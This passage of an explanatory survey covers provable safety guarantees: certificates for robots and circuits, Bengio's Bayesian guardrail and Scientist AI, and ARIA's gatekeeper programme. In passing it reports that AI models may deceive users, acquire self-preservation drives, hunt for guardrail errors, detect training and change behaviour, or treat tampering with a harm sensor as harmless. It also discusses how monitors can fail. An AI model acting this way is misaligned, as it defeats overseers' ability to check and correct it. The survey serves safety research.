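| 1 | 20% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 40% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 60% | 25% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 48.4% |

A learner that has sampled only positions 3 and 4 might propose $V(i) = (i/5)^3$, which meets the conditions at both. This function gives a risk of 0.8% from position 1, about a quarter of the true risk. A verifier that checks every position would reject it at position 1, where $V$ is 0.008 but its expected next value is about 0.021.

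A looser certificate can be more useful than the tightest one. If the floor is slippery and the robot moves towards the stairs half the time, its true risk from position 1 is 20%, so the other two bounds are wrong. The certificate $i/5$ still holds because it is valid whenever the chance of a step towards the stairs is at most one half. It therefore gives a single guarantee for a whole set of world models.

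For the heater with normally distributed draughts, no certificate of this kind is useful, because a large enough draught will eventually come. A weaker condition allows the expected value of $V$ to rise by up to $c$ per step, and the risk over $n$ steps is then at most $V(x) + cn$. If $V$ is 0 at safe temperatures and 1 at unsafe ones, $c$ is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, and the risk bound for a year of ten-minute steps is 1.5%, the same as in the earlier calculation.

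### Neural controllers in nine rooms

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) applied these certificates to systems controlled by a neural network. Their function is at most 1 at the start and at least $\lambda$ at every unsafe state, and it falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its target. Dividing the function by $\lambda$ gives the conditions above, so the chance of failure is at most $1/\lambda$. The steady decrease also rules out the possibility that the system wanders forever. The method can train a controller together with its certificate or check an existing one, and the team tested it on three reinforcement-learning tasks.

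The robot in the corridor has six positions, but a real robot has infinitely many. The method therefore requires the system to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that changing the current state changes the next state by at most a proportional amount. If a condition holds at one point with some margin, it also holds at nearby points, so checking it with that margin on a fine enough grid establishes it for the whole region.

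Strong guarantees need a finer grid because the certificate function must be very steep somewhere. For a failure bound of one in a million, it has to rise from 1 at the start to a million at the unsafe states, while its logarithm rises only from 0 to about 14. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates with the estimates of future reward that reinforcement learning already produces. It cites work by Badings and colleagues on verifying controllers with logarithmic certificates.

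*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) addressed longer tasks. In one, a simulated robot, whose state is just its two coordinates, has to cross a three-by-three grid of rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every move. When a single network was trained on the whole journey, the robot sometimes hit a wall, and the 2022 method could not verify any controller for the task. The researchers divided the journey into shorter trips between rooms, each with its own network and certificate, and allowed four hours of computation for each trip.

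The certificates guaranteed success on individual trips with probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The guarantee for the whole three-trip journey was only 33.0%, because the probabilities multiply. The robot seems to have done much better, since none of the journeys plotted in the paper entered an unsafe area. A better certificate could therefore raise the guarantee without any change to the robot.

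Longer journeys would need far stronger guarantees for each part. To guarantee 20 trips with 99% probability, each trip would need about 99.95%. The 2023 paper helps a little by proving a sharper bound. $V$ can rise only by a limited amount in each step, so it needs many steps to climb from 1 to $\lambda$, and it tends to fall back along the way. In the paper's example with $\lambda = 100$, the bound on failure drops from 1% to about 0.13%.

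### Circuits that must keep returning to a state

Many computer chips must meet requirements that something happen again and again. Model checkers are programs that test whether every possible run of a design meets such a requirement, and they can take days to check even a small circuit. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks as certificates that a design meets the requirement.

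The example is a buffer that fills with seven packets, empties and fills again. To prove that the buffer will always fill again, the certificate assigns each state a whole number that drops at every step until the buffer is full. The number can't go below a fixed limit, so it can't keep dropping forever, and the buffer must eventually fill. The solver only has to check that each step taken before the buffer is full lowers the number.

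The learner trains on random runs of the circuit. The software then converts the network to whole-number arithmetic, and the solver checks the converted version, which is the actual certificate. The method solved 180 of 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The better of two commercial tools solved 156, and the better of two academic tools solved 117. Training usually took less than five minutes, and checking nearly always took longer. The solver found counterexamples that the learner had to train on in only four tasks.

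The networks were small, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. They failed on all ten tasks for a display controller because training stalled, though a network with a different architecture solved nine of them. On a simple transmitter, the method took up to half an hour, while competing tools took seconds.

Giacobbe and colleagues chose common textbook designs and caution that the results may not carry over to other circuits, so this is a benchmark result. It is still probably the closest of these experiments to practical use, because the solver checks the design from which engineers make the circuit rather than an estimate of how a physical system behaves. But as with the Lyapunov functions, the only neural network involved is the certificate, so only the nine-room experiment in the table bears directly on neural controllers.

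| Source | System | State variables | Property | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abate and colleagues, 2020 | Four sets of differential equations | 2 or 3 | Settles at its resting point | 4 of 4 certified | 0.29 to 33 seconds |
| Žikelić and colleagues, 2023 | Simulated robot with neural controllers | 2 | Reaches the target without touching a wall | Success probability of at least 33.0% | Limit of 4 hours per trip |
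| Giacobbe and colleagues, 2024 | Ten circuit designs | 5 registers in the paper's example | An event keeps recurring | 180 of 194 tasks | Limit of 5 hours per task |

### Combining certificates

A verifier that divides the range of each variable into 100 parts has a million cells to check for a system with three variables and a trillion for one with six. If engineers could split the larger system into two parts with three variables each, the verifier would have only two million cells to check. But connected parts affect each other, so a certificate for one part alone may not hold once that part is connected to the other.

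*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) sets out when certificates for the parts of a system can be combined. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. When engineers connect the parts, they check that the guarantees, together with an assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption. They don't need to analyse the inside of any part again.

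As an illustration, take two rooms, where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the squared distances from their target temperatures. A disturbance $u$ affects the first room, and the first room affects the second through a door:

$$\dot{V}_1 \le -V_1 + u^2, \qquad \dot{V}_2 \le -V_2 + \tfrac12 V_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\dot{V}_1 + \dot{V}_2 \le -\tfrac12 V_1 - V_2 + u^2 \le -\tfrac12 (V_1 + V_2) + u^2.$$

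The sum is therefore a certificate for both rooms together, and it falls whenever it is above $2u^2$. The door uses up half of the first room's tendency to return to its target. Capucci and Myers track this amount, which they call the slack, and their rule requires some of the tendency to remain. If each room affected the other with a factor of 1.5 instead, the same addition would allow the sum to grow, as it should, because such rooms could drive each other ever further from their targets.

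The work on the nine-room robot combines certificates for tasks done in sequence, while this method combines them for parts that run at the same time. A power grid would need both. The method has not yet been tested in experiments. Capucci and Myers leave extending it to supermartingales for future work, so it can't yet combine bounds on the probability of failure. The British research agency ARIA funded both this work and *Neural Model Checking*.

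### Small models and real machines

On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, these verifiers would rate about V9 relative to their models, since they give proofs or proven bounds that cover every run the model allows. But the models are tiny. Modeling a car on an empty road already takes four variables (two coordinates, a speed and a heading), and each nearby vehicle adds about four more.

None of the certificates in the table has been used to control a physical system. Running a robot with a learned certificate wouldn't be enough to fill this gap, because some researchers train certificates without checking them. Žikelić and colleagues cite one such method and note that it gives no guarantee. A test would need a checked certificate, a machine, and evidence that the machine behaves as the model assumes.

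Newer work extends certificates to more uses. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the loop of learner and verifier as surprisingly effective across many kinds of certificate, and lists applications including digital controllers for continuous processes. *Complete $\omega$-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers a broad class of requirements for systems that run indefinitely, such as that a robot must keep returning to its charger. Supporting richer requirements makes certificates more useful, but doesn't by itself let a verifier handle more variables.

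*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is closer to the problem of real machines. Engineers can compare a certificate's prediction with what happens. In the corridor, $2^i/32$ should stay level on average while the robot is moving, but on the slippery floor it would rise by an average of 25% per step. A monitor could detect this and stop the robot, but it would need many steps to tell a slippery floor from bad luck, and a robot at position 4 may fail on its next step, before the monitor has enough data.

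## Scientist AI and bounds on the probability of harm

A cleaning robot may have to move before anyone knows how slippery the floor is. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and co-author of the 2024 position paper, wants to leave decisions under such uncertainty to an AI system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. Whenever a robot or AI agent proposes an action, this system would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate is too high.

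The robot's certificates assumed that its dynamics were known. Bengio's system would have to learn the dynamics from data, and several theories will usually fit the data equally well at first. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is right.

### Three theories about a floor

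The system starts by giving each theory a prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The updated probability is called the posterior.

Suppose the robot is waiting at position 1, next to the charger, and engineers have three theories about the floor. Each step goes towards the stairs with probability 1/3 if the floor is dry, 1/2 if it is worn and 2/3 if it is polished. The engineers watch three steps on a fenced-off stretch of the same floor, one towards the stairs and two away from them.

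| Theory | Prior | Probability of the three steps | Posterior | Risk of falling | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60% | 4/27 | 66.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Worn | 30% | 1/8 | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.6% |
| Polished | 10% | 2/27 | 5.5% | 51.6% | 2.9% |

The average risk, weighted by the posterior, is 10.6%, the sum of the last column. If the owner accepts a risk of up to 15%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the robot start. But there is about a one in three chance that the floor is worn or polished, and on either floor the risk is above that limit.

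The 2024 paper offers two more cautious rules. The simpler one picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk, then uses only that theory's risk. Here it picks the worn-floor theory, whose risk is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the robot.

This rule can't underestimate the risk once the true theory has a higher posterior than any other, because another theory can then have the highest product only if it predicts a higher risk than the true theory does. Bengio and his co-authors prove that the true theory eventually has the highest posterior if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the theories are distinct, and the true theory has a prior above zero. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are needed, and three steps may well be too few.

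### How the true theory keeps enough weight

The second rule doesn't require independent observations, which an agent usually lacks because its earlier actions affect what it sees next. The rule relies on $W$, defined as 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory, never rising on average. This makes $W$ a supermartingale, like the robot's certificates.

Suppose the floor is in fact polished. Before any observations its probability is 10%, so $W$ is 10. With probability 2/3 the first step goes towards the stairs, which raises the posterior to 16% and lowers $W$ to 6.25. Otherwise the posterior falls to 5.7% and $W$ rises to 17.5. The average is

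$$\tfrac23 \times 6.25 + \tfrac13 \times 17.5 = 10.$$

The argument that bounded the robot's risk of falling also shows that $W$ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 200, which is 20 times its starting value and corresponds to a posterior of 0.5%. So if the floor is polished, the polished theory's posterior has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.5%, however long the engineers watch. More generally, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior.

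The second rule ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory it has kept. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{i\,\text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau_i)$$

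at every time and for every action.

The lowest prior in the table is 10%, so a 95% guarantee for all three floors needs an $\alpha$ below 0.005. With $\alpha = 0.004$, the rule keeps all three theories after the three test steps. The bound is 51.6%, and the guardrail blocks the robot.

More evidence makes the rule less strict. Suppose the floor is dry and exactly one step in three goes towards the stairs. After 18 steps the rule drops the polished theory, and the bound falls to 20%. After 87 steps it also drops the worn theory, the bound falls to 3.2%, and the robot may start. If the engineers had set $\alpha$ to 0.3, the rule would have kept only the dry theory after three steps and let the robot start then, but there would be no guarantee for the other two floors.

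Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that is easier to compute, which is the highest product in the table divided by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. If the floor is polished, this bound is 5.6% divided by 0.005, or more than 1,100%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

The theorem applies to an ideal reasoner that calculates exact posteriors over a set of hypotheses containing the truth. It usefully identifies the assumptions a real system would have to approximate, but it falls outside all three grades of evidence because it involves no test set, artefact or user.

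### The exploding bandit

The same paper includes a small experiment with a bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines. The bandit has ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward also includes random noise. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible list. It learns from each reward and tends to pull the arms it expects to give the highest rewards.

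If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. This design is meant to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

Before each pull, a guardrail estimates the probability of an explosion for every arm and blocks any arm whose estimate is above a threshold. The researchers compared guardrails based on the two cautious rules with one that uses the average and a "cheating" one that uses the hidden list. They ran 10,000 episodes and varied the threshold.

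With a very small $\alpha$, the second cautious rule blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the rule blocked few arms and the agent died often. Earnings rose with $\alpha$ until the threshold became so loose that early deaths reduced them. The first rule was about as strict as the second with a small $\alpha$, although the experiment violated the first rule's assumptions.

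The average did better than the robot example might suggest. With a strict threshold it prevented every death, and at thresholds between the extremes the second rule performed much like it, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The average would also have blocked the robot if its owner had lowered the limit from 15% to 10%. The reason to use the cautious rules is therefore their guarantee, since the experiment doesn't show that they give a better tradeoff between deaths and reward.

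At a threshold of 10%, the agent often died even with the cheating guardrail, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% chance of dying.

The theorem also gave no useful guarantee for most of the settings tested. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. At larger values of $\alpha$, the rule still overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem required, but mainly for the safer arms. It usually underestimated the risk for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, which are the most important ones for a guardrail to catch.

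This is a benchmark result of the simplest kind, and few real decisions resemble the test. The researchers built it themselves, the true theory was always in the set, and a computer could check every theory.

### From the oracle to Scientist AI

No computer can go through every theory of the world, so Bengio's larger plan is to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Scientist AI, made up of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The paper proposes using the system to help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely.

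Bengio and his co-authors blame current training methods for much of the danger from AI agents. Models trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models trained to earn approval may deceive their users. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, and proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

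A pure predictor could still learn to influence events. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, illustrates this in *The Case for Scientist AI* with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To prevent this, LawZero proposes training the predictor only on a fixed dataset, with no reward that depends on the effects of its answers. The predictor could still forecast those effects, but training would never favour one over another. LawZero calls this requirement consequence invariance.

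The training data would also differ from a language model's. If the caretaker writes that the corridor floor is dry, the dataset would record only that the caretaker wrote this, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the floor is dry. The dataset would state something as a fact only if it came from a source such as a direct measurement, a proof or a program's output. The aim is for the predictor to explain what people write without learning to imitate them.

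The same predictor would also act as the guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, and the system withholds it. The 30% is compared with the risk of harm from not answering. If not answering carried a 1% risk, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42.

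A guardrail with a hidden goal of its own could wave through whatever served that goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

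The paper predicts that $R_{\text{shell}}$ will be tiny because the harms it considers would require many coordinated false reassurances, a pattern that a random predictor would hardly ever produce. The paper also predicts that $C_{\text{bad}}$ will be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

The inequality is simple, and almost all the difficulty lies in showing that its two factors are small. Nobody has measured either. Useful predictors are also extremely rare before training, yet training finds them. Bengio and his co-authors can reply that training selects for usefulness, not danger, but useful and dangerous predictors might share features, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ has to account for that possibility. If training multiplied the share of dangerous predictors by a million instead of 1,000, the bound in the example would be one in a thousand.

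### LawZero's funding and results

LawZero launched on June 3, 2025, with a technical team of over 15 researchers (LawZero, 2025). Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) put the funding at roughly $30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation was also a backer by January 2026 and that Bengio had become more confident that the approach would work.

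Even $40 million is small for an organisation that hopes to supervise the most capable AI agents. Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that he plans to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero intends to use to train and evaluate core components of the system (LawZero, 2026).

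LawZero's output so far is mostly theory. As of late 2026, its research page presents one experiment, which tested existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters rather than Scientist AI. The researchers masked some of a model's internal activations or added noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because such disturbances can occur in training, so a model might use them to recognise that it is being trained and change its behaviour.

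The page lists no trained Scientist AI and no test of one, but it is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 safety case. The safety case also leaves an essential step unfinished, because it states what the conversion of ordinary text into facts and reported claims must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says that the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. There is therefore no published evidence so far at any of the three grades for a working system.

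### Missing theories, imperfect networks and the cost of caution

The 2024 bounds fail if the true theory isn't in the set. Suppose the engineers never think of a worn floor and give the dry and polished theories 50% each. If the floor is worn, the odds between the two theories double or halve with every step, with equal probability. The paper proves that in such a case the posterior of each theory comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, again and again. At times the guardrail will assign almost all the probability to the dry theory and report a risk of 3.2%, when the true risk is 20%.

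Bengio and colleagues reply that when observations are independent, the posterior at least concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. This is of limited help here, because the dry and polished theories are equally close to the truth and both give the wrong risk. They also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as people cautiously imagine what could go wrong without explaining the whole world, but they list this as an open problem. The 2026 safety case doesn't remove the difficulty, because it measures danger against the ideal posterior, which may itself fail to account for a hazard.

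A network would also only approximate the posterior. If it gave the polished-floor theory a probability of 0.3% instead of 5.5% after the three test steps, the second rule would drop that theory, and the bound would fall from 51.6% to 20%. Such mistakes might ordinarily be rare, but an agent optimizing for approval of its actions has an incentive to look for them. Bengio and his co-authors propose adding safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high, which is sensible as long as the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable.

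A related worry is that the network might contain information about a danger but not report it. The 2026 design includes an Explainer, which generates reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Training would penalize reasons that don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since the network may contain information that it can't express in words. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to produce a long series of coordinated errors, so their argument again depends on the two unmeasured factors.

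Bounding the probability of harm also requires some way to determine what counts as harm. The 2024 approach doesn't require developers to write a formal definition, and a posterior over several readings of an instruction could keep the system from committing to the wrong one. But the approach does require data that carries information about harm, and the paper leaves the source of that data to future work.

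Such data can mislead even when it contains no mistakes. Suppose a sensor on the robot records falls. Under one theory, harm means falling, and under another, it means the sensor recording a fall. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the observations equally well, so a system that trusted only the second might rate covering the sensor as harmless. With a small enough $\alpha$, the cautious rule will very probably keep both theories until the sensor first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

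The same caution can make a guardrail useless. A false theory may agree with the true one about everything observed so far but predict that some new, harmless action will be a disaster. Because both theories fit the past data equally well, their relative weights stay where they started, and the rule may have to keep the false theory for as long as nobody tries the action. Bengio and colleagues recognise this as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. A mentor can do this in a corridor, but it is harder with a new drug or an unfamiliar state of the power grid.

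Richer sets of theories make the problem worse. A common way to assign priors is to halve the probability for each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory that takes 1,000 bits, about a short paragraph of text, would have a prior of about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still. Even with $\alpha$ that small, a large dataset could rule out many wrong theories, but not those that differ from the true one only in situations nobody has seen. Raising $\alpha$ until the guardrail allowed useful work, as in the middle settings of the bandit experiment, would forfeit the guarantee.

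## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: funded teams and demonstrators

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding a guardrail that would let an AI system act only after a machine had checked a proof that its actions stay within agreed limits. Bengio's guardrail would instead be a trained network that estimates the risk of each action. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and ends in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 position paper, launched the programme and ran it for more than a year. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

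### The plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA (2025) called this guardrail a "gatekeeper", an AI capability designed to find and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents. For an electricity network, an AI system would design a controller and produce a certificate that the controller keeps the chance of a blackout below an agreed limit. A much simpler program would then check the certificate. If the check failed, the controller would not be used, even if it performed well in simulation.

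ARIA divided the work into three "technical areas". TA1 would build the languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates. TA2 would do the machine learning needed to get frontier AI models to produce controllers and certificates in many domains. TA3 would test the result in settings where mistakes have serious consequences. The archived call on Ammann's programme page gives energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples.

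The demonstrations also had a political purpose. As Ammann recalls in the programme's updated plan of May 2026, ARIA hoped to show that AI could be worth a lot of money in safety-critical industries while working under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, which would give users much narrower access than a chatbot does. For example, a network operator could obtain a controller with its certificate but could not ask the same model how to attack the network.

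### Teams and money

ARIA later renumbered the technical areas. In its documents from 2024 and 2025, TA2 means machine learning and TA3 means applications. The machine-learning track no longer exists, and TA2 has meant applications since May 2026. The table uses both sets of names.

| Track | Work | Teams | Money announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 | Theory: languages for models, specifications and certificates | 22 projects | Not stated | 15 active and 7 closed in August 2026 |
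| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | Infrastructure and user interfaces | 3 to 6 planned | £14.2m | 27 to 30 months, from June 2025 |
| TA1.4 | Law, governance and public preferences | 6 | £3.4m, and £1m for a later phase | Up to 18 months, from March 2025 |
| TA2 (old) | Machine learning | Up to 5 in phase 1, one in phase 2 | £18m for phase 2 | Phase 2 cancelled, money moved to tooling |
| TA3 (old) | Applications, phase 1 | 9 | Not stated | Phase 2 cancelled |
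| TA2 (new) | Applications, starting with cybersecurity | 8 projects | £22m | Until late 2027 |

The figures for infrastructure and interfaces come from a call for proposals by ARIA (2025), which also describes a planned decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue. The TA1.4 figures come from a call by ARIA (2024).

The sums in the table total £58.6 million, nearly the whole budget, excluding the 22 theory projects and the nine first-phase application teams. Some of the figures are upper limits, so ARIA may have spent less than it offered, or it may have added money since. The table therefore shows ARIA's priorities more reliably than its actual spending.

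Most of the theory projects are at universities. Alessandro Abate at Oxford leads one on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads one on supermartingale certificates, the functions that bounded the cleaning robot's risk of falling. Radu Calinescu's team at York works on a common framework for random systems. Stefano Gogioso of the company Hashberg led a project on verifying neural networks. That project has closed, which may only mean that it finished on schedule.

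At least nine of the 22 projects on Ammann's list have titles that refer to category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures fit together. The reasoning behind this heavy commitment to one approach is that engineers already describe many systems with diagrams, such as Petri nets, electronic circuits and the syntax trees of programs, and that these diagrams share rules for how they are joined. Even the heater combines a program that switches on and off, a temperature that changes smoothly and random draughts. A shared theory of how such parts join might let one team connect its model of the boiler to another team's model of the weather without rewriting either.

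The six TA1.4 teams study questions that a proof can't settle. According to Ammann's list, Markus Brill at Warwick works on combining different people's safety preferences, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI systems that follow the law. A team from Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA works on safety checks that preserve privacy.

A company may want to convince a regulator that its controller is safe without handing over the code. The regulator also needs to know that the proof applies to the controller in use. A thermostat maker could prove one version of its firmware safe and sell another, and the proof would still pass any proof checker.

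### The toolkit as designed and as built

As of late 2026, Ammann's programme page says the teams are "building and testing" the toolkit. They have published mostly theory so far, such as the April 2026 rule for combining Lyapunov functions by Capucci and Myers, who lead two of the projects. The thesis lists CatColab among the works that motivate or extend the programme's ideas.

The May 2026 thesis describes a much more ambitious system, built on a common language for world models. A model's set of possible states only has to be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it. The possible temperatures of a room satisfy this, since the ranges −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −3 to 3 and so on eventually include every number. Ammann compares the language's hoped-for role to that of the 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases, but she expects AI agents to be the heaviest users.

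To illustrate the planned database, suppose two AI agents are revising the heater proof at the same time. One raises the outdoor limit from 15 °C to 18 °C to allow for warmer weather. The highest temperature after a step with the heater off rises from 24.5 °C to 24.8 °C, so the proof still works. The other agent keeps the 15 °C limit and adds the tenants' portable heater, which contributes up to 0.4 degrees per step. That proof also works, with a highest temperature of 24.9 °C.

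The changes affect different lines of the model, so ordinary version-control software would merge them without a warning. Together, however, they allow the room to reach

$$0.9 \times 25 + 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 25.2.$$

ARIA wants a database that stores models and proofs as structured objects rather than text. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different approaches without waiting for one another. Agents could be required to supply a proof with each change. If merging their changes would violate a 25 °C limit, for example, the merge would fail and the agents would learn that this limit was the reason.

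A database that checks proofs in parallel, rechecks only what has changed and merges the results could be very useful if AI agents start to write proofs much larger than any today. But it would be more complicated than a small trusted kernel, and a bug in the merging could let a false theorem through. The safest arrangement would probably be to develop proofs in the database, then export each finished proof and check it from the beginning with a small independent kernel.

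The design also includes interfaces for people. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need help examining them. She wants some tools that reveal hidden assumptions and troubling cases, and others that compare the world model with incoming data while a system runs. TiCoder, which asks a user to choose between two outputs, is a small example of the first kind. A comparable tool for a power grid would have to select cases for an engineer to review from a very large number.

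### SAILS and the supply of medicines

SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) has the fullest public description of the first-phase application projects. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH, lead it. The team interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified and validated what it considers the most promising uses of safeguarded AI. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test safeguarded AI systems, according to Ammann's programme page.

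A hypothetical example shows what the interviews and models could contribute to a guarantee. A depot supplies a medicine to hospitals. Weekly demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 100 packs and a standard deviation of 20, and one week's demand doesn't affect the next. Deliveries take at most two weeks. An AI system places an order every Monday, and the specification requires the chance of running out in a year to stay below 1%.

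The AI system can be as complicated as its makers like, because a simple gatekeeper can check its orders. The gatekeeper adds the packs in the depot to the packs on order and approves the AI system's plan only if the total is at least 450. If the total is lower, the depot places a standard order that brings it up to 450.

All 450 packs will have arrived by the start of the third week, so the depot can run out by the end of that week only if the hospitals take more than 450 packs in three weeks. They take 300 on average over three weeks, with a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{3}$, or about 34.6. Since 450 is 4.3 standard deviations above average, the probability that demand exceeds it is about 0.00075%. Adding up the probabilities for 52 weeks gives at most about 0.04% a year, well within the limit.

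If deliveries can take three weeks instead of two, 450 packs have to last four weeks. Average demand over that period is 400, with a standard deviation of 40, so the depot has about an 11% chance of running out in any given week. The bound for the year is therefore more than 500%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

This is why 80 interviews are a sensible way to start. Somebody who has run a depot for years can tell a modeller what the supplier's contract leaves out, such as that customs paperwork holds up a lorry every August. But people tend to remember typical delays better than the worst ones, and the guarantee depends on the worst ones, so the team would also need delivery records to justify a limit of two weeks.

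Suppose an epidemic raises average demand to 140 packs a week and the supplier can't send more than usual. Even with 450 packs in hand or on order, the depot would have about a 19% chance of running out, so a fixed limit of 1% would rule out every plan, including the best available. One type of specification in the thesis instead limits how much more likely harm becomes than if the AI system did nothing. The gatekeeper could then approve any plan that made a shortage no more likely than the existing orders would. Someone would still have to define "doing nothing", because the depot must place an order every Monday.

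The specification also allows an order for a million packs, most of which would expire on the shelf. A practical specification therefore needs a limit on waste, and perhaps on how much one depot can take when others are short. The people affected would have to negotiate those limits, and the TA1.4 teams study such negotiation in general terms.

SAILS has models and chosen applications, but ARIA's summary lists no proved bound and no system in service, so it doesn't yet count as a result on a real artefact. The models could still be valuable if the team publishes them and people in the industry check them, since few supply chains have a formal model that outsiders can read.

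### The other first-phase projects

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine first-phase application teams, two of them led by Oxford. The teams work on subjects including automated driving and biopharmaceutical manufacturing. The thesis and the programme page report no quantitative guarantee from any of the nine.

That isn't a failure by ARIA's terms, because the first phase was meant to lay the groundwork for using safeguarded AI in one or more domains. The tools that would have produced the guarantees were still being designed. Working demonstrations would naturally have come in the second phase, which ARIA cancelled. The nine projects therefore don't show whether such guarantees are practical, since nobody made a full attempt.

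They would have faced quite different difficulties. A supply-chain planner can be what Ammann calls certified decision support, where the AI system makes a recommendation, software checks it against a formal model, and a person has time to consider it. A car has to act within a fraction of a second. For systems that must act that quickly, she proposes three connected parts: a main controller, a monitor that checks for problems, and a backup controller that takes over. The certificate would have to cover all three together.

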